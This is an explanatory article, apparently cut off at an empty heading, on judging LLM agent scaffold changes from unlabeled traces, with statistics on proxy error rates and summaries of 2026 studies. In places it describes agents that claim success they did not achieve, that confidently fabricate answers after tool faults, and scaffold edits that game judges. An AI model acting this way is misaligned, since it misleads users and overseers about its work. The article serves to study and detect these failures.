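# Judging LLM Agent Improvements from Unlabeled Execution Traces, and When the Signals Mislead

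## What does an execution trace record, and why judge an agent by it?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading their results. A tool is any program the model can run by writing a call to it, such as a web search, a command line or a payment system. Companies use agents to change software, deal with customers and draft legal documents. They also keep changing the agents, by rewording an instruction or adding a tool, and after each change they need to know whether the new version works better. The direct way to find out is to check finished work against a trusted standard. Often no such standard is available, so developers rely on the record of each run instead.

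*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model's parameters and the scaffold, which is everything around the model that shapes its work. The scaffold consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic (the code that decides, for example, which tool to route a request to). Many papers call the scaffold a "harness" or "workflow"; OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* defines the harness as "the full contract around the model". An evaluation harness is the separate infrastructure that runs an agent on test tasks and grades it. Scaffold changes are usually quicker and easier to undo than retraining. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build deployed agents for *Measuring Agents in Production* and found that 70% relied on prompting an off-the-shelf model and did not tune its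 parameters.

A rollout is one attempt by an agent at one task. Its trace, also called a trajectory or transcript, is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls, tool results, errors, timings and final output. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides this material into the agent's starting inputs, the loop in which it acts and reads the results, and the outputs. The loop can take a handful of calls or thousands of steps, and how much of it is recorded depends on whoever built the logging. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such records, reports that most logging methods keep operational data such as inputs, results and running times, while fewer keep the model's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted.

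### A refund, step by step

In an invented example, a customer writes to an airline's agent that she can no longer travel and wants the €240 for her booking refunded to her card. The scaffold gives the agent the airline's refund policy and a few tools that read and write the booking database. The trace contains four tool calls.

| Step | Tool call | Recorded result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the booking | OK: refundable fare, €240, card ending 1818 | 1 s |
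| 2 | Refund €240 to card ending 1881 | Error: payment method not found | 1 s |
| 3 | Refund €240 to card ending 1818 | Error: timeout | 30 s |
| 4 | Refund €240 to card ending 1818 | OK: refund issued | 2 s |

The agent then writes to the customer that her refund is complete and that the money will arrive within five days.

The tools' return status is the most obvious evidence here. The last refund call returned "OK", so a rule that checks only the final call marks the run as a success.

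Counts are nearly as easy to extract: two errors, two retries, four calls, 34 seconds. It is harder to tell whether they count for or against the agent. The agent caused the first error by swapping two digits, which it corrected at once, while the second error came from the payment service. Length is just as ambiguous, since checking the refund ledger after the timeout would have made the trace longer but put the airline's money at less risk.

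The trace also records the agent's closing claim, its statement that it has done the job. If the agent claims success but the run failed, the run is a false success. The claims alone aren't enough to work out how common false successes are.

The trace does not show the final state of the database, so it cannot settle whether the customer was refunded once or twice. A timeout means only that no reply arrived in time. The payment service may have carried out the call in step 3 and lost the reply, in which case step 4 paid the customer a second time and the ledger now shows €480. Or step 3 did nothing, and the ledger shows a single refund of €240. The trace is identical in both cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the distinction with a flight booking, where the agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists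 in the database. For refunds, a Salesforce engineering post similarly recommends checking the billing system rather than the chat transcript.

If the agent had made one more tool call to read the ledger back, the trace would have recorded the missing fact. Whether an agent makes that call depends partly on the scaffold's design. Two versions of an agent can therefore differ in how much of their work their traces show, regardless of how well they do it, which makes the traces harder to compare.

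If the fare instead carried a €30 cancellation fee, the correct refund would be €210. Every status in the table would stay the same if the payment tool accepted any amount up to the ticket price. The trace would now contain the mistake, because it would include both the fare conditions and the amount, but a reader would have to compare the two to notice it. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the software enforces some rules but not others. It rejects a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but it does not enforce the baggage allowance, so the agent has to work out from the written policy how many bags the customer must pay for.

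### Why trusted labels are scarce

An unlabeled trace has no gold label, which is a trusted mark of whether a run succeeded, given by a human expert or an official grader. Gold labels are meant to measure true success, meaning whether the run did what the task required, but even good ones can be wrong. The grader in τ-bench compares the final database with an annotated goal state and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass this check after processing a return that the customer never confirmed, which breaks the policy. Anthropic describes the opposite error, in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the policy that served the user better. A proxy signal is any score that developers compute without gold labels and use in place of true success.

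Benchmarks come with graders because their makers design the tasks to be graded. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues wrote each simulated customer's instructions so that only one final database state could be correct, then ran each retail task more than 40 times to find remaining ambiguities. Real customers do not word their requests this carefully. Yao and colleagues say that evaluating real-world agents often requires end users to judge whether the agent resolved the problem and domain experts to judge whether it followed the rules.

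In other fields, even defining a correct result is hard. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes work in which correctness is rarely binary and scientists judge results by inspecting them. Where no ground truth existed, the evaluators measured how far the agent's solution departed from a scientist's. This is workable, but it also penalises an agent whose solution is different without being wrong. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark drawn from companies' production requirements, makes a similar point about commercial work, where domain experts define quality along several dimensions.

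Experts can supply labels, but this is slow and expensive. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation, and that three quarters of the teams they interviewed work without a formal benchmark. User complaints cost less, but Anthropic notes that they are sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. For example, a customer who receives the same refund twice may well not report it.

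Traces, by contrast, accumulate as a by-product of ordinary operation. In the procedure in OpenAI's guide, people and a model comment on a handful of traces, the developer turns the comments into repeatable tests, and the results inform proposals for the next scaffold change. Traces also hold some evidence that a pass or fail leaves out. For example, an agent that repairs a bug by copying the fix from the project's version history gets the same pass as one that worked the fix out. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test is meant to predict how the agent will behave in practice, and that a success by shortcut may not survive a small change in the environment. This is a fair argument for reading traces alongside outcomes, but it is less helpful to a developer who has only the traces, since, as Wang and colleagues put it, detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

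### The problem stated formally

Let $h$ be a scaffold, $t$ a task and $x$ the trace that the agent produces when it attempts $t$ with $h$. The trace is random, because the same model can act differently on two attempts. Let $U(t,x)$ be the true utility of the run, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. The value of a scaffold is its expected utility over the tasks that it will meet in future:

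$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;x \sim h(t)}\,[\,U(t,x)\,]$$

The developer wants the $h$ with the highest $V(h)$. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agents in the Dark*, set out the problem in these terms and call $U$ latent, since nobody observes it directly. What the developer can compute is a proxy score $S(t,x)$, averaged over $n$ tasks from the past:

$$\hat{S}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(t_i, x_i)$$

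Choosing the scaffold with the highest $\hat{S}$ is then a bet that it also has the highest $V$. Gold labels would not remove all the risk, because a finite sample is noisy and next year's tasks may differ from last year's. More runs reduce the noise but not the gap between $S$ and $U$, because a proxy that accepts double refunds will still accept them after a million runs.

The refund case calls for a refinement. There, utility depends on the final state of the world, $s$, as well as on the trace, so the fuller expression is $U(t,x,s)$. Engineers call such a setting partially observable. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes τ-bench in this way, with a hidden state made up of the database and the customer's unspoken context, of which the agent sees only tool outputs and messages. The most that anyone can extract from the trace is then a probability,

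$$q(t,x) = P(U = 1 \mid t, x).$$

Suppose one in five timed-out payments still goes through, and the rest of the refund run is correct. Then $q = 0.8$, and only checking the ledger, not reading the trace more carefully, can move it towards 0 or 1.

### Four uses of a proxy

The first principle in Kirgis and colleagues is that the goal of an analysis sets its burden of proof, so how reliable a proxy has to be depends on what the developer uses it for. A developer searching traces for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, can check every hit by hand and should worry mainly about misses. Relating an agent's behaviour to its success rate requires a classifier that limits both misses and false positives.

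Diagnosing a failure is the least demanding use of a trace signal. The developer already knows that the refund went wrong, perhaps because an accountant found the second payment, and wants to find the step that caused it. A signal that flags the timeout is useful even if it also flags a dozen harmless steps, because a person will review the flagged steps and discard the harmless ones.

Grading a single run places stricter demands on the proxy. The airline might want to close a case automatically when the agent has succeeded and pass it to staff when it has not. Two rates then matter. Sensitivity is the share of successful runs that the proxy marks as successful, and if it is low, staff spend time on cases that were fine. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that the proxy marks as successful, and each of those errors closes a case that still has a problem. Any rule will sometimes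 misclassify a run with $q = 0.8$.

To rank two scaffolds, the developer needs only averages, so a proxy that misjudges many single runs may still put the better version first. If timeouts are equally common in both versions and both handle them the same way, the hidden double payments affect both equally. The proxy becomes unreliable when a change to the scaffold shifts it independently of the actual outcomes. For example, if a new line in the prompt tells the agent always to assure customers that their refund is complete, the rate of claimed success will probably go up while the ledger stays the same.

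Developers rely on the proxy most when it steers a long search, in which a program generates many candidate scaffolds, keeps those with the highest scores and builds new candidates from them. (Retrospective Harness Optimization, the method in *Evolving Agents in the Dark*, performs one round of selection, using the agent's own preferences between traces as the score.) A search that tries hundreds of variants may well come across the reassuring line in the prompt, which a developer comparing two versions might never think of, and will keep it because it scores well. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the proxy continues to rise after true success has stopped rising or begun to fall. Evidence that a proxy works on pairs of versions written in good faith is therefore not enough to show that it is reliable in a search.

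### The families of signals

The refund trace already contained tool results, counts and a closing claim. Developers can get more signals by using more computation. They can have a language model, called an LLM judge, read the trace and decide whether the agent did the task or which of two runs is better. They can also use self-verification, in which the agent checks its own work by reviewing it or by writing and running tests. Or they can run the task several times, see whether the answers agree, and use the majority answer as a pseudo-label, a model-generated substitute for a gold label.

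Each of these can be accurate about what it measures and still mislead. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of automatic detectors that label behaviour in traces, found outputs that were correct under the detector's rule but incomplete or misleading as descriptions of the trace. In the refund run, a count of two errors is correct, but it doesn't show whether the customer was refunded once or twice.

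| Signal family | What it observes | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results | The status and content that each call returned | Effects that the tool did not report, such as a payment behind a timeout; whether the call was the right one to make |
| Log statistics | Numbers of errors, retries, steps and tokens; running time; cost | The purpose of a step; whether a long run reflects confusion or care |
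| Closing claim | The agent's statement that it finished the task | Facts that the agent misread or never checked |
| LLM judge | The text of the trace, including contradictions such as a refund that ignores a fee | The state of the world outside the trace; requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Self-verification | Faults that the agent's review or tests look for, sometimes with fresh evidence from running them | Requirements that the agent misunderstood and so does not test |
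| Agreement between rollouts | Whether repeated attempts reach the same answer | An error that the attempts have in common |

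## When does an imperfect score still tell which of two agents is better?

A developer comparing two versions of an agent usually uses the proxy to mark each run as a pass or a fail, then prefers the version with more passes. This can work even when the proxy is wrong about some runs, if it is wrong equally often for both versions.

### From error rates to an apparent success rate

Let $p$ be the share of an agent's runs that truly succeed. Let $s$ now stand for the proxy's sensitivity and $f$ for its false-positive rate. A pass can come about in two ways. Either the run succeeded and the proxy recognised this, which accounts for a share $s \cdot p$ of all runs, or the run failed and the proxy passed it anyway, which accounts for $f \cdot (1-p)$. The apparent success rate $q$ is the sum:

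$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (s-f)\,p$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this formula for LLM judges and illustrate it with a judge that has $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$. With this judge, an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.60, and an agent that never succeeds still scores 0.30. Above a true success rate of 75%, the score is too low instead of too high, because the judge then rejects more successes than it accepts failures.

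The score is therefore a poor estimate of how good either agent is. Comparisons are more forgiving. If agents A and B share the same $s$ and $f$, the constant term cancels:

$$q_A - q_B = (s-f)\,(p_A - p_B)$$

As long as the proxy passes successes more often than failures, so that $s - f$ is positive, the better agent has the higher expected score. But an imperfect proxy shrinks the gap between the agents. With $s - f = 0.6$, a true lead of 5 percentage points becomes an apparent lead of 3. Statisticians call $s - f$ Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for a coin toss. Fiedler (2026) obtains the same relation in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* and points out that a judge that picks the better of two outputs distorts win rates in the same way.

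### When the proxy favours the worse agent

Now suppose the two agents fail in different ways, and the proxy misses a larger share of B's failures than of A's. It has $s = 0.9$ for both agents, but $f = 0.3$ for A and $f = 0.5$ for B.

| Per 100 runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 50 | 45 |
| Successes that the proxy passes | 45 | 40.5 |
| Failures that the proxy passes | 15 | 27.5 |
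| Apparent success rate | 60% | 68% |

Agent B is worse by 5 points and appears better by 8. Splitting the apparent gap into its parts shows why:

$$q_A - q_B = (s_A - f_A)(p_A - p_B) + (s_A - s_B)\,p_B + (f_A - f_B)(1 - p_B)$$

The first term is the true lead after shrinkage, here 3 points in A's favour. The second is zero because both agents share $s$. The third is $-0.2 \times 0.55$, or 11 points in B's favour. The difference in $f$ here is 20 points, but an increase from 0.30 to about 0.355 would be enough to cancel A's lead.

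The reversal can't be detected from the unlabeled scores alone, because each agent has three unknowns and only one observed number. A score of 0.68 fits a true success rate of 45% with $f = 0.5$, but it also fits a rate of 63% with $f = 0.3$, in which case B would be the better agent by a wide margin. Gold labels on some of the runs make it possible to estimate the error rates and correct the score, which running more unlabeled tasks does not.

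Fiedler measured a reversal of this sort on single answers rather than agent runs. Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions, and two larger models judged whether each model's written reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing the option it chose. Gemma 3's true lead in biology was 4.8 points, but Mistral Large's judgments put it 12.7 points behind, and Gemma 4 31B's put it 11.5 points behind. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so a developer relying on either judge would have had statistical support for choosing the wrong model.

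Most of the error here came from differences in the judge's sensitivity. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, and by the formula above, this difference alone lowers Gemma 3's score by about 17 points. The set-up probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the true label depended on the chosen option while the judge read only the reasoning, so rejecting a right answer with thin reasoning counted as a mistake. Still, agents have a similar problem when one version does a job properly but leaves less evidence of it in the trace.

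### Which scaffold edits change the error rates

The simplest example is an instruction to close every run with a confident summary, which makes failures look finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that, across all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, LLM judges tended to score failed runs higher when the agent had claimed success than when it had admitted failure. On tasks without a closing message, the judges treated long, complex sequences of tool calls as a sign of completion, even when none of the calls had changed anything. An edit that makes an agent look up more records could therefore also raise $f$.

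If the proxy checks only that the last tool call returned "OK", a loop that retries a refund until it gets that status will push $f$ towards 1. The loop may also refund more customers twice, so that true success falls while the score rises. Edits can lower $s$ too. An agent told to mention every remaining doubt may get fewer passes for correct work, and a scaffold that cuts long tool results from the trace may remove the evidence a judge needs.

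Because $f$ is an average over all failures, an edit can also change it by changing the mix of failures, even if the proxy treats each kind as it did before. Suppose 50 of an agent's 100 runs fail, 30 through crashes and 20 through quiet errors. The judge passes 10% of the crashes and 60% of the quiet errors, which makes 15 wrong passes and $f = 0.30$. A developer then adds code that catches tool errors and lets the agent continue, and ten of the crashes become quiet errors. The judge now passes 20 of the 50 failures, so $f$ is 0.40, and with $s = 0.9$ the score rises from 0.60 to 0.65 even though the agent completes no more tasks than before.

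The assumption of equal error rates is therefore about the two agents as much as the judge. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge's error rates can depend on the traces it reads, so they cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another. The paper's proposed protocol has not yet been tested on real agent evaluations with live judges. How much $f$ typically changes between two versions of the same agent has to be measured. It is likely to change least when an edit affects neither what the agent writes nor what the scaffold records, for example when a developer replaces a slow database index with a fast one.

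### Why accuracy on single runs is the wrong test

It is tempting to validate a proxy by the share of runs that it classifies correctly, and to trust its rankings if that share is high. But accuracy and ranking depend on the errors in different ways. The proxy's error rate on an agent's runs adds the two kinds of mistake, $(1-s)\,p + f\,(1-p)$. The error in the agent's score is the difference between them:

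$$q - p = f\,(1-p) - (1-s)\,p$$

Wrong passes raise an agent's score and wrong fails lower it, so they offset each other. Any remaining error affects the ranking only if it differs between the agents.

A proxy can therefore be poor on single runs and still rank agents correctly. With $s = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$, it misclassifies 40% of all runs, but if both rates hold for both agents, the better agent will score higher given enough runs. Conversely, a judge that classifies most runs correctly can still rank the agents wrongly. Suppose again that A and B have true success rates of 50% and 45%, and that the judge makes no mistakes on A but passes one in ten of B's failures. It classifies 94.5% of B's runs correctly, yet B scores 50.5%, above A's 50%. If nothing else is known about the judge's errors, the correct order is guaranteed only when its error rates on the two agents add up to less than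 the true gap. For a 5-point gap, that requires more than 97.5% accuracy on each agent if the error rates are equal.

Fiedler's results on law questions show that a less accurate judge can estimate the gap between two models better than a more accurate one. Gemma 3 was actually ahead of the other model by 2.6 points. Judging by the reported error rates, Mistral Large assessed only half of the individual answers correctly, while Gemma 4 31B assessed 69% correctly. Yet Mistral Large estimated Gemma 3's lead at 2.5 points, while Gemma 4 31B put Gemma 3 behind by 4.0. Mistral Large had overrated both models by about 39 points, so its errors cancelled. Fiedler calls this luck, which seems right, since nothing about the judge ensured that the errors would match. Gemma 4 31B's wrong result was less conclusive than the one in biology, because its confidence interval just included zero.

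### How many runs a comparison needs

So far the scores have been expected values, which a developer would see only after a very large number of runs. With a finite number, chance can reverse the order even if the proxy treats both agents alike. A common standard asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of declaring one where none exists. The number of runs per agent is then approximately

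$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,q_A(1-q_A) + q_B(1-q_B)\,\right]}{(q_A - q_B)^2}$$

The two constants come from the normal distribution, 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% chance. The bracket measures how much pass-or-fail results vary. Because the gap in the denominator is squared, small differences take many runs to detect. With gold labels, $q$ is $p$, and telling 50% from 45% takes about 1,560 runs of each agent. With the proxy at $s - f = 0.6$, the scores are 60% and 57%, and telling them apart takes about 4,230 runs of each.

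In general, the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/(s-f)^2$. A proxy with $s - f = 0.2$ needs about 25 times as many runs as gold labels, but using it may still be cheaper if labels require an expert and runs require only computing time.

Those figures assume that each agent attempts its own random selection of tasks. Running both on the same tasks usually helps, because much of the variation between runs comes from some tasks being easy and others hard. If both agents fail a very hard task, that task lowers both scores and leaves the difference alone. What matters is how often the agents disagree. Let $b$ be the share of tasks on which only A passes and $c$ the share on which only B passes. The variance of the difference on one task is

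$$b + c - (b - c)^2$$

and it takes the place of the bracket in the formula for $n$. Two agents at 50% and 45% whose results are unrelated disagree on half of all tasks. If they disagree on only 20%, the cost with gold labels drops from 1,560 runs each to about 620.

| | Gold labels (gap of 5 points) | Proxy with $s - f = 0.6$ (gap of 3 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per agent, separate tasks | 1,560 | 4,230 |
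| Runs per agent, same tasks, true outcomes differ on 20% | 620 | 3,290 |
| Chance of the right order with 100 runs each, separate tasks | 76% | 67% |

Pairing helps the proxy much less. The figure of 3,290 assumes that the proxy's mistakes on the two runs of a task are independent, so it often passes one run and fails the other even though both had the same true outcome. If the proxy misjudges the same tasks whichever agent attempts them, more of the error cancels and pairing helps more. Fiedler likewise recommends estimating uncertainty from the differences on each item, because this directly captures how correlated the two models' results are.

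Using a larger sample or giving both agents the same tasks does not correct for a difference in $f$. In the example where B wins by 8 points, the worse agent ranks first about 88% of the time with 100 separate runs per agent, and almost always with 1,000.

### The best of ten equal scaffolds

Developers usually compare more than two versions. Suppose they score ten scaffolds on 100 tasks each and keep the one with the highest score, but all ten have a true success rate of 50%. Each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100}$, or 5 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner should therefore score about 57.7%, which is 7.7 points too high, even though it is no better than the other nine. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it happens even when gold labels are used to score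 every task correctly.

The best score among equally good scaffolds tends to be too high, and the expected excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 7.7 points for ten scaffolds to about 12.5 for 100. Using the same 100 tasks for every scaffold reduces the excess, because all the candidates then share part of the error in their scores. If half of the error variance is shared, the expected excess for ten scaffolds falls to 5.4 points.

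Picking the scaffold with the highest score is still sensible because scaffolds do differ, but that score tends to be higher than the scaffold's true success rate. If true success rates vary between candidates with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the measurement noise is also 5 points, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. Scoring the winner again on held-out tasks, which were not used in the search, corrects this bias. If the score is a proxy, picking the highest one also favours candidates with a high $f$, and repeated rounds of selection can make this error grow.

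### Noise and lost gains in the 2026 experiments

Several papers from 2026 show how large these effects are in practice. They all use official benchmark graders, so the noise they report doesn't include the errors a proxy would add.

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name that diagnoses failed traces and edits the scaffold to prevent similar failures. Park and colleagues compared it with GEPA, which rewrites prompts, and Meta-Harness, which has a coding agent rewrite the scaffold more freely. Most such work runs each search only once because searches are expensive. Park and colleagues ran each method a second time from the start and tested the resulting scaffolds on the same 112 held-out tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark of personal-assistant work on a simulated smartphone. The figures are averages over three executions of each scaffold, with the standard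 deviation between executions.

| Scaffold | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSaddler | 60.7% ± 2.4 | 58.6% ± 0.5 |
| GEPA | 47.9% ± 3.4 | 50.6% ± 0.5 |
| Meta-Harness | 51.5% ± 5.2 | 51.2% ± 2.2 |
| Unedited agent (no search) | 51.5% ± 4.9 | – |

AutoSaddler's lead over the unedited agent held up under repetition, at 9.2 and 7.1 points. Smaller differences are less reliable. The unedited agent's score varied by about 5 points between executions on the same tasks with the same scaffold, so a single execution could easily hide a 5-point improvement or show one that isn't real. GEPA scores lower than Meta-Harness on these 112 tasks but higher, by 54.6% to 53.2%, on the full test set of 300, which includes them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that two searches are too few to characterise a method statistically.

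The same paper shows how much of an apparent gain can disappear on the test tasks. AutoSaddler keeps the scaffold that scores best on a set of development tasks, and it uses lessons from the results on those tasks to guide later edits. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the development score rose 21 points, from 52.6% to 73.7%, while the test score rose from 40.0% to 50.0%. The split was random, so the two sets should be about equally hard on average. But the development set had only 19 tasks, so the gain there was four more tasks solved, and picking the best of many candidates could produce a good part of that by luck. The test gain was also four tasks, out of 40. On GAIA2, the selected scaffold scored 72.3% in development and 62.0% on the test, but the test tasks came from different simulated users, so some of the drop may reflect harder tasks.

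Small development sets are still much better than none. When Park and colleagues removed the development check and relied instead on the tasks that had prompted the edits, AutoSaddler's score on the 112 GAIA2 tasks fell from 60.7% to 50.0%, slightly below the unedited agent's score.

Another check is whether the candidate with the highest development score also does best on the test tasks. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches for Agent Harness Optimization*, took the ten scaffolds with the highest development scores from a Meta-Harness search and ran them on the test tasks. They then compared the test score of the scaffold that had the highest development score with the highest test score among the ten.

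| Tasks and model | Development tasks | Test tasks | Test score of development winner | Highest test score of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics, Gemini 3 Flash | 250 | 200 | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Olympiad mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 250 | 200 | 29.0% | 32.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 58 | 44.8% | 46.6% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repairs), Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 250 | 63.6% | 63.6% |

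In three of the four settings, another scaffold beat the development winner on the test. The development ranking may have been wrong, but the winner's curse also inflates the highest test score. If ten scaffolds all had a true score of 46%, with independent errors on 200 problems, the highest measured score would be about 5 points too high. The excess would be somewhat smaller if they were tested on the same problems. A 3-point difference is therefore compatible with a development ranking that overlooked no better scaffold, and the difference on Terminal-Bench is a single task. Dong and colleagues accept both imperfect development rankings and optimistic selection on the test as explanations. Nobody should report the highest test scores in the right-hand column as a method's performance, because a developer choosing a scaffold to deploy has no test scores to choose by.

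The gains can also fail to carry over to new tasks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let an automatic search use the official tests of Terminal-Bench 2.1 while it revised a scaffold. The average success rate of a single attempt rose from 67.6% to 69.7% on the tasks used for the search. When they evolved the scaffold on one set of tasks and evaluated it on another, its advantage did not generalise. Even the 2-point gain was within the noise, since the same unedited scaffold with the model GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one experiment and 56.9% in another. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports that gains in earlier studies also shrank markedly or disappeared on new tasks, and it evaluates its own method only on held-out tasks. A developer without labels can likewise compute the proxy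 on fresh tasks. This removes the luck from the winner's score, but if the winning scaffold has a higher $f$, its $f$ will be higher on the fresh tasks too.

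## What do tool results, log statistics and an agent's own claim of success show?

The proxies that take the least compute need no further model calls. A short script can read from the trace whether each tool call returned an error, how many steps the run took and whether the agent ended by claiming success. Each establishes a definite fact about the run, but usually a narrower one than whether the run succeeded.

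### Return statuses and exit codes

A command-line program ends with an exit code, which by convention is 0 if the program reported no error. Web services return a similar status code, where 200 means "OK". An exit code of 0 or a status of 200 shows that the call ran and the tool reported no error, but not that the agent chose the right call.

An error status doesn't prove that the run failed either, and some errors are a sign of good work. For example, when a coding agent writes a test to reproduce a bug, the test should fail before the agent fixes the bug.

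In software repair, a wrong fix can run without errors and pass the agent's own tests, so exit codes may not distinguish it from a correct one. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 traces from 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects. They found 12 bugs that no agent solved even though the correct repair changes at most ten lines in one file. In all 12 cases the best agent found the right file, and the agents' repairs ran and passed their own tests. The agents usually treated a symptom instead of the cause. One bug doubled the resolution of a figure each time a program saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The agent edited four files that control the display, while the correct repair was three lines in the code that saves the figure.

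### Wrong results with a clean status

A tool can also return a wrong result without an error. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, give an example from a commercial data service that filters records by job seniority and number of employees. They sent it four requests that differed only in spelling and format:

| Seniority | Employees | Records found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
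| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | (no filter) | 160,884 |

All four requests returned status 200 with no error message. The service requires "vp" and a comma in the range, so only the first request worked as intended. The request with the hyphenated range found the same number of records as the one with no range, which suggests that the service ignored the range. An agent cannot tell from the empty result whether the filter was misspelt or no records matched. A script that flags empty results would catch the second request but miss the third, and it would also flag every correct search that finds nothing.

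*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent API failure as a response that looks successful but does not answer the request, and measures such failures in 15 real APIs (the interfaces through which programs call a service). *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, attributes silent failures to the whole chain of agent, wrapper, API and tool. The wrapper is the code that translates the agent's call into the service's format. It is usually part of the scaffold, so a developer who rewrites it can change how often silent failures occur without changing any status in the trace.

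In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. An error count therefore leaves out the failures that agents are more likely to miss. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked, so an agent's complaint about a tool is also weak evidence that the tool failed.

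An agent that misses a tool's fault may invent an answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs with a faulty tool and confidently fabricated an answer in 6% to 26%. The fabrications arose when the agent accepted bad data before any retry, so the trace of such a run may be short and show no errors.

### An experiment with a corrupted calculator

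Studying how an agent handles a wrong tool result requires knowing which results are wrong, so *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* deliberately corrupted the tool. Eight models solved school arithmetic problems with a calculator, in up to 1,000 traces each. Every calculator call had a 15% chance of returning a wrong value, typically off by 1 or 2 or with two digits swapped. The prompt told the models to use the calculator but did not warn them that it could be wrong.

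A detector then counted a run as re-checked if the agent repeated a calculation in a later step. The other two columns below show what happened to the wrong values, where the trace made this clear. In a "quiet" replacement, the agent continued with a different value, often the correct one, without repeating the call or mentioning the error.

| Model | Runs with a re-check | Wrong values used | Wrong values quietly replaced |
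|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 11% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16% | 3% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18% | 8% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15% | 4% | 18% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1% | 10% | 85% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 28% | 2% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 63% | 37% |

The first column includes runs in which no fault occurred, so the rates understate how often some models responded to a fault. The two gpt-oss models repeated about two thirds of the faulty calculations, Gemma repeated 41%, and Mistral and Llama repeated almost none. Mistral used a tenth of the wrong values and Llama used nearly two thirds, a difference that the re-check count does not show. Mistral had evidently done the arithmetic itself, which the detector could not register.

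The detector also made the opposite error, because it counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. One of the paper's authors reviewed 81 runs for signs of verification and disagreed with the detector on 14. In 12 of these, the detector had counted something as a check that the reviewer did not. Most of the disagreements were on runs by Nemotron, the model most prone to loops. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.29.

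Two annotators who had not seen the automatic labels judged whether the agent had verified anything in each of 40 random runs, and they agreed on 30. Because most runs contained no check, they would have agreed on about 26 by chance, and kappa was again 0.29. They agreed every time on whether the final answer was correct. So when a developer reports that a new version "verifies its work more often", careful readers may disagree about whether a given trace counts as verification. A narrower count, such as how often the agent reads a record back after changing it, would be easier to defend.

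The agents also checked much less on a harder task. In a second experiment, they looked up molecular energies and used the same calculator to do sums with them, and again some of the results they received were wrong. They used 97% of the wrong energies and repeated only 2 of 718 faulty lookups. No model repeated a faulty calculation, and the same five models used 63% of the wrong calculator results, up from 11% on the easier task. The numbers and the size of the faults differed between the tasks, so the paper claims only the direction of the change. The change is consistent with models catching a tool's error when they can do the sum without the tool. If so, an agent's record of checking on easy tasks is a poor guide to its behaviour where the tool is the only source.

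### Error counts, retries and loops

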